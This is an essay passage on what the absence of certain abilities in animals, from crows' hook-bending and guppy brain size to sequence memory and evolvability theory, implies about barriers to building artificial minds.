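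### Betty's wire

Researchers can also overestimate animals' abilities. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) reported that a captive crow called Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. She repeated this in nine of ten valid trials, according to Scientific American's *Crafty Crow Rivals Primates in Toolmaking*. Wild crows of her species were known to make hooks from forked twigs, but nobody had seen them bend the material. Betty became a textbook example of an animal solving a new problem by insight.

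*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reported that bending tools is part of these crows' natural behaviour. Science News' *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick* describes tests with 18 wild-caught birds. The tests raised the possibility that Betty had bent twigs before she came to the laboratory.

This does not mean that Betty was only following a fixed routine. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), she found new ways to bend an unfamiliar material, and modified it correctly on four of five trials in which she had to unbend it. The University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt ‘clever crow’ rethink* (2016) also mentions rooks, which bent wire in a 2009 experiment although they do not use tools to find food in the wild. Betty could certainly make a hook out of wire. How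 she did it is a separate question, and the early reports made people too confident that she used insight. Observers had made the opposite mistake with her wild relatives by failing to notice that they bend tools too.

Publishing practices probably make overstatement more common. *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of researchers in the field, found frequent complaints that journals reject negative results. If failed tests go unpublished, a chance success looks more impressive than it should. This matters a great deal to an argument from absence, because a single animal with the capability disproves a strict barrier, so a single mistaken report can wrongly convince people that no such barrier exists.

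### Which absences are secure

We can be most confident that a capability is absent when it would be hard to overlook, as open-ended language would be. A species that had it would constantly produce new combinations, and listeners would not need a subtle statistical test to find them. The bonobo recordings, by contrast, contained seven common single calls and 19 types of pair. Townsend, who believes that some of these pairs are nontrivial, told Scientific American that they are orders of magnitude less complex than human language. The absence is less certain in species whose calls few people have studied.

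Technology that builds up over many generations is also very unlikely to have escaped notice in a living species, since it leaves tools, buildings and waste behind. Copying knowledge directly between brains would leave no such objects, but animals that could do it would not need to practise. In Bridges and colleagues' experiment, observer bees foraged beside a skilled bee for at least 30 sessions, and ten of the 15 still failed to learn. Every experiment in which an animal struggles to learn what its neighbour already knows is a small piece of evidence that such copying does not occur, at least in that species.

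Claims that animals lack insight, or cannot learn anything they could not invent themselves, are much weaker. They usually rest on a few tasks and a few species, and a better-designed task could overturn them. Claims of absence are also weaker when researchers define the capability by a hidden mechanism, because two animals can achieve the same result in different ways.

Even the well-established absences have limits that affect where a barrier could be. If bonobos or tits do combine calls by a rule, then natural selection has already produced some compositionality, and any barrier would have to lie between that and the ability to form an unlimited number of sentences, which is still missing.

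## Did evolution have any reason to build it?

A capability that could have evolved may be absent from nature because animals that had it would have left no more offspring than animals without it. The altered trade-offs described by Bostrom and colleagues are explanations of this kind. To support such an explanation, biologists have to show that the capability could have evolved and that its drawbacks for an animal would have been at least as great as its benefits.

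### Guppies with larger brains

The most direct evidence comes from guppies, small tropical fish that breed quickly. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend an experiment in which they bred guppies for brain size. They split each of three separate populations into a line bred for larger brains and a line bred for smaller ones. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size.

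That figure is the difference between the lines selected for larger brains and those selected for smaller ones, so it overstates how much brains grew. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) reports that third-generation fish in the larger-brained lines had brains about 4% heavier than those of the original stock. Still, the change took only a few generations and appeared in all three populations. Chen and colleagues infer that selection acted on genetic variation already in the stock, not on new mutations. The stock descends from more than 500 wild fish, so wild guppies presumably carry similar variation. If slightly larger brains had been a net advantage in the wild, selection would probably have produced them long ago.

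In the same experiment, female guppies learned to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it. The experimenters then put up the cards without food and noted which side each fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The smaller gut fits Aiello and Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that an animal with limited energy can grow a larger brain only by spending less energy on another organ that uses a lot of it. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, because other species may compensate for larger brains in other ways.

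Even in guppies, larger brains did not come at the expense of every trait that takes resources to grow. In *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) found that large-brained males had longer tails, 12% larger orange spots and 32% more iridescent skin. They had expected that these males might have to put less into ornaments.

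### Were the large-brained fish really cleverer?

In *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that the number task showed better cognition in large-brained fish. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or large-brained fish might have been hungrier because their brains used more energy. Large-brained fish might also have preferred the card with four symbols from the start, or noticed visual cues more readily. Healy and Rowe also questioned a change in symbol size between training and testing.

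Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the experiment, so all of them must have eaten during it. In a separate test of 24 females, the two kinds of fish did not differ significantly in their willingness to eat. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in their preference for four symbols. The proportions of the brain's regions had not changed either, which made a shift towards vision unlikely. A change in the size of the symbols might explain why fish failed the test, but it would hardly explain why one kind of fish did better than the other.

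Several of these replies rest on non-significant results, which are weak evidence when the samples are small. Later work helps more. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) again found no difference in willingness to eat. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn the route through a maze to a female, which neither hunger nor a liking for four symbols can explain.

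Natural selection favours better learning only if it helps fish survive or breed. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain size. After six weeks, they added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Brain size did not significantly affect males' survival, perhaps because large-brained males were more colourful and therefore easier for predators to see.

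In relative terms, the females' survival rose by about 15%. If a female's expected number of young were proportional to that survival rate, the gain would make up for broods up to 13% smaller. In a river, a larger brain could be a net benefit or a net disadvantage. The fish in the streams got almost as much food as they could eat, which probably hid some of the disadvantage of a large brain, and they shared a small space with a predator, which probably raised the benefit. Where food is scarce and predators are few, fish with smaller brains may well do better.

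A larger brain also did not enable the fish to get faster at adjusting to repeated changes in a task. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, tested 96 females from the same lines, whose brain sizes by then differed by about 15%. Each fish learned to get food by pushing aside a red disc and not a yellow one, or the reverse. (Both discs had food under them, so the fish could not choose by smell, but only one disc would move.) After 30 trials the experimenters swapped the colours, and they repeated this for a total of ten swaps. Some species learn to expect the swaps and adjust faster each time. Neither the larger-brained nor the smaller-brained guppies did, and both made more errors as the swaps went on.

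Large-brained females did learn faster after each swap. They also made more mistakes on the first trial with the new colour, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as better memory of the old one. The extra brain tissue therefore improved abilities the fish already had but didn't produce the new strategy. Perhaps that strategy needs a much larger brain, or one organised differently. We can't tell which from this experiment, because neither group acquired the strategy.

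Building a larger artificial network takes more money for chips and electricity, but nothing else in the machine has to shrink to make room. The guppies' smaller guts and broods are therefore no reason to expect that larger artificial minds will be hard to build. The colour experiment is a mild warning that more of the same material may not produce a new ability. But 15% is a small difference in size, and an engineer with enough budget can make a network ten times as large.

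### Where planning ahead pays

A capability may also be more useful in some places than in others. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) asked where thinking several moves ahead would help an animal. They simulated prey crossing a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator moved, on average, one and a half times as fast.

Some of the prey acted from habit. They picked a route that had worked before, favoring the most rewarding ones, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did. The others planned each move by first simulating their own possible moves and the predator's responses, up to 5,000 imagined situations each time. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also part of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games such as chess.

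Mugan and MacIver imitated open water by removing all obstacles and letting the prey see one to five squares ahead. Planning became more useful as the prey saw further, but habit worked about as well as planning at every distance. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the grid, so there was little to decide. They imitated land by letting the prey see as far as obstacles allowed and varying the number of obstacles. Habit again matched planning when there were very few obstacles or very many. The planners survived clearly more often with a moderate number, when open ground alternated with cover. They hid behind obstacles and used them to mislead the predator. This advantage disappeared when Mugan and MacIver limited the planners' sight to five squares or fewer.

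Air lets animals see roughly a hundred times as far as water does, and the patchy layouts resembled savanna. Fish may therefore plan little because planning would rarely help them. If so, their failure to evolve planning would be much weaker evidence that it is hard to build. Suppose that 20 independent lineages all lack a capability. It would be useless to 15 of them, and each of the other five would have a 10% chance of evolving it if there were no barrier. Its absence then raises the probability of a barrier from 0.3 to only 0.42, whereas it would raise it to 0.78 if all 20 lineages had that 10% chance.

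The simulation is less helpful for explaining why many land animals don't plan. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that the cost of computation may have held them back. The time that planning takes grows exponentially with the number of steps considered, while a habit always takes the same time. Their simulated planners paid nothing for this extra thinking, and they also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator. The results therefore show where planning would bring a benefit, but not whether the benefit would exceed the cost. (The habit-driven prey had an unrealistic advantage too, since they started with successful routes that the planners had found for them.)

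Some behaviour that looks like planning may not require looking ahead. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated earlier experiments in which orangutans, bonobos and ravens had seemed to plan. A model that only learned the value of situations and actions from experience reproduced the main patterns in their results. This does not prove that the animals learned that way, but if the simpler method is enough for such tasks, an engineer who cares only about the result could use it.

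An engineer can decide that planning is worthwhile whatever the terrain, but can't as easily avoid the exponential growth in the number of possible plans. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 4,000 ways to make six moves, which is roughly as far ahead as the simulated prey could look. The shortest way to safety took 14 moves, and there are about 268 million ways to make those. A computer could check that many, but for 30 moves the number exceeds a billion billion. More electricity lets a planner that checks every branch look further ahead, but each extra move requires four times as much.

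Planning less often also reduces the computation required. Mugan and MacIver tested a mixed strategy in which prey planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas and otherwise followed habits. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

### The price of longer sequences

Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind argue in *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023) that a similar explosion explains much of the difference between human and animal minds. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. An animal with m possible actions can perform m^l different sequences of l actions. If r of these lead to a reward and the animal tries sequences at random, it will need about m^l / r attempts to find one.

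The table shows the count for an animal with ten actions and a single rewarding sequence. The times assume one attempt a minute for twelve hours a day.

| Actions in the sequence | Possible sequences | Time for that many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.4 days |
| 5 | 100,000 | 139 days |
| 10 | 10 billion | 38,000 years |

Real animals search less blindly than this, but they still take a long time to learn long sequences. Lind and Jon-And cite observations of wild chimpanzees that needed nearly four years to learn to combine the five basic actions of cracking a nut with stones. A short-lived animal could not spend that long on a single skill.

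A process called chaining can make long sequences of actions easier to learn. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) describe in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* how an event that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in itself. A dog that often hears a click before it gets food will learn to do things just to hear the click. The action that leads to the click can then become part of a longer chain, as the value spreads backwards one step at a time.

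Suppose an animal can start one step from the reward, then two steps, and so on. At each stage it has to find only one new action, which takes about ten attempts, so a chain of ten actions would take around 100 attempts, plus some repetition, instead of 10 billion. Trainers can arrange such conditions, but they are often missing in nature. Other animals sometimes help. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, mention small birds that approached milk bottles because they saw other birds there, and then learned for themselves to pierce the foil caps.

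### Remembering what came first

Chaining requires an animal to recognise its current situation, but not to remember the exact order of earlier events. Language does require memory for order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language*, calculated when such a memory would be an advantage. An animal that meets n different stimuli and responds only to the latest one has n situations to learn about. If it responds to the last two in order, it has up to n squared situations to learn about.

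In their model, the expected number of good decisions over a lifetime is:

good decisions = f × [T − K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^T)]

T is the number of experiences in a lifetime, and f is the share of cases in which the remembered stimuli contain enough information for a good decision. K is the number of possible sequences multiplied by the number of experiences it takes to learn the right response to one of them. In the main example, learning a response takes ten experiences, and f is 0.5 for an animal that remembers one stimulus and 0.75 for one that remembers two.

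With 20 stimuli and 10,000 experiences, an animal that remembers only one stimulus makes about 4,900 good decisions, and an animal that remembers two makes about 4,750. With 100 stimuli, the first makes 4,500 and the second about 360. The animal with the better memory would eventually make better decisions, but it dies before it has learned enough to benefit. Jon-And and colleagues conclude that, with 10,000 experiences, remembering two stimuli is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 20 to learn about, far fewer than most animals meet. In a simulation with 500 stimuli, learners that used the last two needed more than 80,000 trials to reach a level that the others reached in about 5,000.

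Jon-And and colleagues suggest that animals get by with a less demanding kind of memory, in which each stimulus leaves a trace that fades. Recent events have stronger traces, but the animal does not store their order as such. Lind and Jon-And illustrate this with zebra finches that learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB and to ignore others, including AAB and BBA. A bird that had learned the rule "the first and last sounds match" would have responded to ABBA, but the finches mostly ignored it. A fading memory would explain this, because ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned to ignore.

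If this account is right, language might have been useful to many animals, but the memory it depends on would have been a burden to nearly all of them. Jon-And and colleagues think this changed in early humans, who had many opportunities to learn and plenty of useful information that came in sequences.

The evidence about other species is less clear than the arithmetic. In a 2025 experiment by Reindl and colleagues, a person dropped two items, each either a paper ball or a valuable treat, into an opaque tube. Choosing the tube was correct only when the ball went in first and the treat second. Reindl and colleagues took their results as a sign that earlier studies underestimated animals. *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (Lind, Wartel and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of the 47 monkeys passed the training. Three of 13 chimpanzees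 completed all 300 test trials without learning the task, and one of them succeeded after 324.

The chimpanzees' difficulty fits the idea that learning order takes them a lot of training. The monkeys' failure is weaker evidence, since an animal can fail training for many reasons other than poor memory for order. Humans learned the task much faster, but they did not receive the same treatment. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) explores another explanation of the gap, in which people and animals both group stimuli into chunks but with different settings. On that view, animals may be able to store some sequences in order.

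The number of attempts matters less for a designer because each attempt can be very quick. A program trying a million sequences a second in simulation would get through 10 billion in under three hours. But if each sequence had 20 actions instead of ten, the same program would need about three million years. With ten possible actions, a machine a million times faster can search sequences only six actions longer. A robot that has to try each sequence in the real world gains even less.

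Better learning can save much more than greater speed can. The model of Jon-And and colleagues treats every sequence as a separate lesson, so an animal that has learned what to do after A and then B has learned nothing about what to do after C and then B. People do not learn language this way, since they understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it. An artificial network that applies what it learned from one sequence to similar ones would also need far fewer examples than the number of possible sequences suggests. The designer still has to find such a network and pay for the data to train it, but much of the learning time in the model comes from a particular way of learning that a machine need not use.

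## Could evolution have reached it?

A capability could be very useful to animals and still never evolve. Natural selection can spread only the variants that organisms produce, and every intermediate form has to survive. Biologists have disagreed for decades about how often traits are missing from nature because of these limits rather than because they would have been of little use.

### The dispute over constraint

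In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked a habit they called the adaptationist programme. Biologists would divide an organism into separate traits and propose a story about what each trait was good for. If a trait seemed imperfect, they explained this as a trade-off with another useful trait, so selection still explained everything.

The spandrels in Gould and Lewontin's title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome that rests on round arches has spandrels, so the architect did not create them for the mosaics, even though the mosaics fit them well. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are by-products of this kind, and that a lineage's inherited body plan and way of growing can shape its evolution more than selection does.

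An adaptationist who notices a missing trait will look for its drawbacks, such as the smaller guts and broods of the large-brained guppies. In Gould and Lewontin's view, a trait with no serious drawback could be missing because no embryo ever produced it. Explanations based on constraint are as easy to invent as explanations based on usefulness, so both need testing.

In 1985 the biologist John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias or limit that the way organisms develop places on the variants they produce. Because the definition covers biases, a constraint may make a form rare without making it impossible.

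One of those colleagues, David Raup, had already mapped the shells that molluscs could have. Many shells are tubes that coil around an axis and widen as the animal adds material at the opening. In the 1960s Raup described such shells with a few numbers, including how fast the tube widens, how far it lies from the axis and how far it moves along the axis with each turn. A tube that widens slowly and stays in one plane makes a flat coil like an ammonite's. If it also moves along the axis, it makes a snail's spire, and if it widens very quickly, it makes something like one half of a clam. Real shells filled only a small part of Raup's map. (The maps of possible minds use the same technique.)

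Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, points out that Raup did not attribute the empty regions to a developmental constraint, because the missing shells follow from the same growth rule as the real ones. Some of the missing shells may just work badly. A coil whose turns do not touch, for example, probably needs more material to be as strong as one whose turns do. But Raup's rule is geometric and does not show that any mollusc has genes that could produce the missing shapes, so the map cannot settle whether they are absent because they work badly or because molluscs cannot produce them.

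### Breeding butterflies into an empty region

Selective breeding can test more directly why a trait is missing in nature. Breeders select for the trait, so if it still fails to appear, its uselessness in the wild cannot be the reason.

Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) tried this with *Bicyclus anynana*, a small African butterfly, in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*. Its wings have rows of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. Butterflies with one large eyespot tend to have other large ones, and the same is true of especially black eyespots. The correlation between two eyespots was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour. The genetic correlations were also similar, at 0.58 and 0.68, with considerable uncertainty in both.

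The experimenters bred some lines to change two eyespots in the same direction and others to change them in opposite directions, such as one larger and one smaller. In each generation they usually measured about 200 females per line and bred from the most extreme 35 to 40. They ran every treatment twice, for ten generations each time. The table gives the response per unit of selection. A value of 0.3 means that the trait moved 0.3 units for every unit by which the chosen mothers differed from the average.

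| Trait | Both eyespots in the same direction | The two eyespots in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Breeding easily changed the sizes of the two eyespots independently, and the lines soon contained combinations of large and small eyespots not seen in the original stock. It could also make both eyespots blacker or both more golden, by two to three standard deviations, but after ten generations no butterfly had one black eyespot and one gold.

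Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how eyespots develop. Cells at an eyespot's centre release a chemical signal that weakens as it spreads. Each centre has its own signal strength, which largely determines the eyespot's size. The surrounding cells turn black where the signal is above one threshold and gold where it is above only a second, lower threshold. All the eyespots on a wing seem to share these thresholds, so a mutation that changes them changes every eyespot. To test this, the experimenters pricked the wings of pupae where there is normally no eyespot, which causes one to form. These extra eyespots were also more golden in lines bred for gold eyespots than in lines bred for black ones.

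The size experiment used eyespots on the upper side of the butterfly's forewing, while the colour experiment used eyespots on the underside of the hindwing. However, breeding for opposite eyespot sizes on the forewing also made the sizes of the two hindwing eyespots diverge, so those eyespots can change independently in size at least. Allen and colleagues accept that other explanations remain. The stock may by chance have lacked rare genes that would have separated the colours, or past selection may have linked the colours more tightly than the sizes.

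We can't tell from ten generations of one laboratory stock what evolution would do in ten million years, but the pattern across related species is similar. Eyespots on the same wing often differ in size but hardly at all in colour proportions, though those proportions do differ between species. This is reasonable evidence of a lasting constraint on evolution. The constraint doesn't limit someone painting a butterfly, who can make one eyespot black and the next one gold.

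Development can also prevent selection from perfecting a trait while still letting it get close. The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* separated 12 to 14 million years ago and have evolved very similar warning colours. *Perfect mimicry between Heliconius butterflies is constrained by genetics and development* (Van Belleghem, Alicea Roman and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 matching pairs of populations and found small, consistent differences in the band across the forewing. The paper also examined butterflies in which other researchers had disabled a gene that controls black scales. Disabling it altered about 21% of the forewing in *erato* and 10% in *melpomene*. One small area was affected only in *erato*, and the wild butterflies of the two species differ in the same place. Birds may also be too poor at seeing the remaining differences for a closer match to help the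 butterflies survive. Either way, the two species evolved nearly the same pattern despite differences in the genetics behind it.

### Development explains the successes too

Salazar-Ciudad objects to treating development as a constraint. In an earlier study of the same butterfly, researchers got the sizes of two eyespots to change independently and concluded that there was no developmental constraint. He replies that the sizes could change only because the butterfly's development allowed it, so development helps explain why some changes succeed as well as why others fail. He argues that calling development a constraint assumes bodies would otherwise vary equally in every direction, and that nobody has proposed a way of growing that would make this possible. Since infinitely many forms don't exist, he thinks it makes sense to ask why one is missing only if there was a reason to expect it.

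This seems right, and it fits the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, in which an absence is weak evidence unless the capability was likely to appear. It does not undermine the butterfly experiment, because the success with size was a good reason to expect success with colour.

A simple model shows how many combinations of traits may be out of reach even without selection. Borenstein and Krakauer (2008), in *An End to Endless Forms*, represented an organism's genes as a row of ones and zeros, and its traits as another row. Each gene pushes each trait up or down at random, and a trait appears if the pushes add up to more than zero. With 18 genes and 18 traits, there are 262,144 possible sets of genes and as many possible sets of traits. Since many sets of genes give the same result, only about 5% of the sets of traits, or roughly 13,000, ever appear, whereas an engineer who can set each trait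 directly can choose from all 262,144. The model keeps the pattern of pushes fixed, but real development also evolves, so the true share could be quite different.

### When two changes help only together

Even if development can produce a form, selection may not be able to reach it. Take two genes with two versions each, and suppose that the population starts with a and b:

| Genes | Fitness |
|---|---|
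| a, b | 1.00 |
| A, b | 0.95 |
| a, B | 0.95 |
| A, B | 1.10 |

Suppose a population has variants a and b of two genes, which can mutate to A and B. Having both A and B is best, but either one alone is harmful. If mutations arise one at a time and only beneficial ones spread, the population stays at a and b forever. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, notes that biologists commonly make this assumption, which is reasonable when mutations are rare enough for each to spread before the next appears.

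Real populations can sometimes cross such a valley. Suppose each of the two mutations happens once in 100 million births. A mutant with only one of them and a fitness of 0.95 starts a line that dies out after about 20 individuals on average, any of which might acquire the other mutation. The double mutant then appears about once in 250 trillion births. A population of a billion bacteria would take around 250,000 generations to produce one, and a population of 10,000 large animals would take around 25 billion. (This leaves out sexual reproduction, which can bring two mutations together but also separates them.) Animals with brains may therefore be unable to cross a valley that barely delays bacteria.

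A third gene may also open a path around a fitness valley, as it does in some landscapes Kaznatcheev describes. Suppose that a change from c to C raises fitness to 1.02, that A then raises it to 1.04 and B to 1.06, and that changing C back to c raises it to 1.10. Each step raises fitness, and the population ends up with A and B, so it is hard to infer a barrier from two genes alone. Kaznatcheev also reports that a landscape of four mutations in a malaria parasite gene has two separate peaks, which shows that valleys do occur in nature. But at that time, biologists had fully measured only landscapes with six or fewer genetic positions.

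### What selection can learn

Valleys are one difficulty. Another is flat ground, where nothing shows selection which way to go. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, analysed this problem by treating evolution as a kind of learning. In his model, an organism meets n conditions, each of which is on or off, and every combination has one best response. For example, a cell might do best to make a certain protein only when particular other proteins are present. Write f(x) for the best response to a combination x and r(x) for the organism's actual response, with +1 for acting and −1 for not acting. Then:

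performance = average of f(x) × r(x) over the combinations the organism meets

A perfect organism scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants by their performance over a limited number of experiences. It keeps a mutant that does noticeably better than its parent or, if there is none, one that does about as well. "Limited" means the numbers may grow like n² or some other fixed power of n, but not like 2 to the power of n. For n = 100 conditions, n² is 10,000 and 2 to the power of n is about 10 to the power of 30. Valiant calls a class of best responses evolvable if a population starting from any point can get close to any member of the class in a limited number of generations.

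Suppose the best rule is to act only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and each is on half the time. An organism that always acts scores −0.75. If it acts only when condition 1 is on, it scores 0.25. Also requiring condition 2 raises the score to 0.75, and requiring all three raises it to 1. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

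For parity functions, by contrast, the best rule is to act when an odd number of certain conditions are on. If those are conditions 1, 2 and 3, an organism that considers only 1 and 2 is right exactly half the time and scores 0, the same as an organism that considers entirely the wrong conditions. Getting closer to the right set brings no reward until the set is complete, and with 100 conditions there are about 10 to the power of 30 possible sets.

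Rules that are not parity functions do not help either. For any rule, the squares of its scores against every possible parity function add up to 1, so it can score 0.01 or more against at most 10,000 of them, a negligible fraction. For almost every parity function, all the mutants a population tries would score so close to 0 that no realistic number of experiences would reveal a difference between them. Valiant took the formal proof from earlier work by Kearns on learning from statistics.

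### The same task for a designer

An algorithm can learn parity functions easily if it sees individual examples. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 if a condition belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter:

- Conditions 1 and 2 are on, and acting is right: s1 + s2 is odd.
- Conditions 2 and 3 are on, and acting is right: s2 + s3 is odd.
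- All three are on, and acting is wrong: s1 + s2 + s3 is even.

The first and third equations imply that s3 is 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1, so the set consists of conditions 1 and 3. With 100 conditions, about 110 random examples are nearly always enough, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. The method needs correct examples, and nobody knows a fast method for large sets when some of the answers are wrong.

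The algorithm succeeds because it can match each answer to its conditions. Selection responds only to the number of young an animal leaves, which reflects the combined effect of all its choices and doesn't show which ones were right.

Feldman made this difference exact by proving that a class is evolvable in Valiant's sense if and only if a learner can master it with correlational statistical queries, as *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) recounts. Such a learner can only propose a function and ask for the approximate average of that function multiplied by the right answer, without ever seeing an example. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* extends the equivalence to environments where the best response changes slowly over time.

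Within the model, then, parity functions are provably hard to evolve but not hard to design. How far this result applies to animals depends on its assumptions. The proof assumes that all combinations of conditions are equally common and that evolution has a single stage with a single goal. Valiant argues that evolution proceeds in many stages, each building on the products of the last, and that it can build structures of any complexity if each layer is useful by itself. For example, 100 conditions form only 4,950 pairs, so a population could find a two-condition parity function by trying every pair. A chain of 99 such functions would compute the parity of all 100 conditions, and evolution could build it if every link helped the organism.

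Valiant concedes that parity functions look biologically unnatural, and says his theory predicts this. But we would also expect it if no organism had ever needed to know whether the number of true conditions in a large set was odd or even. The absence of large parity functions in nature is therefore weak evidence for the theory, which is supported mainly by its proof.

### Too far to the nearest peak

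*Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) argues that on some fitness landscapes, a population would take too long to reach even the nearest local optimum. This challenges biologists' usual assumption that a population soon reaches one and stays there until conditions change.

If each mutation is either helpful or harmful regardless of the other genes, a population with n genes in two versions each reaches the fitness peak in at most n improvements. When genes interact, the climb can take much longer, even if no two mutations help only in combination. A landscape without such pairs has one peak and a short uphill path to it from every point, but selection may not follow that path. In one example with six genes, a population that starts two mutations from the peak and always adopts the most beneficial mutation takes 14 steps to get there. With 120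 genes, the same construction takes about 2.3 billion billion steps, which at one step per second is five times the age of the universe.

The most general result is that on the hardest landscapes with valleys, no evolutionary process can find a local optimum in a reasonable time, even with sexual reproduction, large jumps or temporary losses of fitness. Kaznatcheev had proved a version of this in 2013 by translating a known hard puzzle into a fitness landscape, so that each improvement in the puzzle became one uphill mutation. Such hard landscapes can arise even when each gene's contribution to fitness depends on only two other genes.

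These results rest on different assumptions. The 120-gene example assumes that mutations spread one at a time and that the best available one always spreads. The general result allows any process but relies on the conjecture that some problems of finding a local optimum have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but it is unproved. All of the results assume that the landscape stays fixed, and they concern the worst cases that a mathematician can construct. *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four* (2024) adds bad cases in which the interactions between genes form a network close to a simple line. But Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons proved that the climb is always fairly short if each gene has two versions and the interactions form a tree.

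There is little evidence so far on whether living things face hard landscapes. Puchta and colleagues tested 981 single mutations of one yeast gene and found none that improved on the normal version, so that gene seems to be at a peak. Li and colleagues tested 207 mutations of another gene and found two clear improvements, so that gene is not at a peak, though there could be many reasons for this. Kaznatcheev also points to long-running experiments in which microbes' fitness gains get smaller but show no sign of ending, as we would expect on a hard landscape.

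Some processes may also speed up the search. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that the time needed to find a new biological function often grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even when selection guides the search over a broad area. But they found that the time becomes manageable if some process, such as gene duplication, keeps supplying copies of a starting sequence that is already close to one that performs the function.

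A population on a hard landscape keeps improving, and it may lack a capability only because it has not reached it yet. For an engineer, the general result is more worrying than a valley, because it applies to every fast search method, including any that people might invent. Some researchers have argued similarly that general learning is intractable for any machine. But the general result applies only to an engineer who must find a local optimum of that particular landscape. Engineers can settle for a design that is good enough, or describe the problem differently so that the search becomes easier.

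### Backpropagation in brains and machines

Brains probably lack the exact form of backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks, because it corrects earlier connections using the weights of later ones. In a chain of two connections with an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5 and a second weight of 2, the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the output should have been 1.5, the error is 0.5. The correction to the first weight is proportional to the error times the second weight times the input, or 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. If the second weight were −2 and the output were again too low by 0.5, the first weight would have to change in the opposite direction.

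The first connection therefore cannot change correctly without information about the second. This is easy in a computer, because all the weights are in memory. In a brain, the second weight is the strength of a synapse on a different cell, and nerve fibres carry signals in only one direction. A brain using exact backpropagation would need a separate set of connections running backwards, whose strengths stayed matched to the forward ones as those changed. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, was among those who dismissed this as unrealistic in the 1980s.

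Timing is another problem, because the network has to store each unit's activity from the forward pass while the errors travel back, and the errors must not disturb that activity. Neurons also mostly communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, but the calculation requires smooth responses with a definite slope.

None of this rules out an approximation of backpropagation. In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues trained networks that sent error signals back through fixed random connections instead of ones that mirrored the forward connections. The networks still learned, because their forward weights adjusted until the random feedback became useful. Bartunov and colleagues later found that this and several other brain-like methods did much worse than backpropagation at recognising objects in a large set of photographs. Better approximations may exist, and the cortex has many backward connections that could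 carry error signals.

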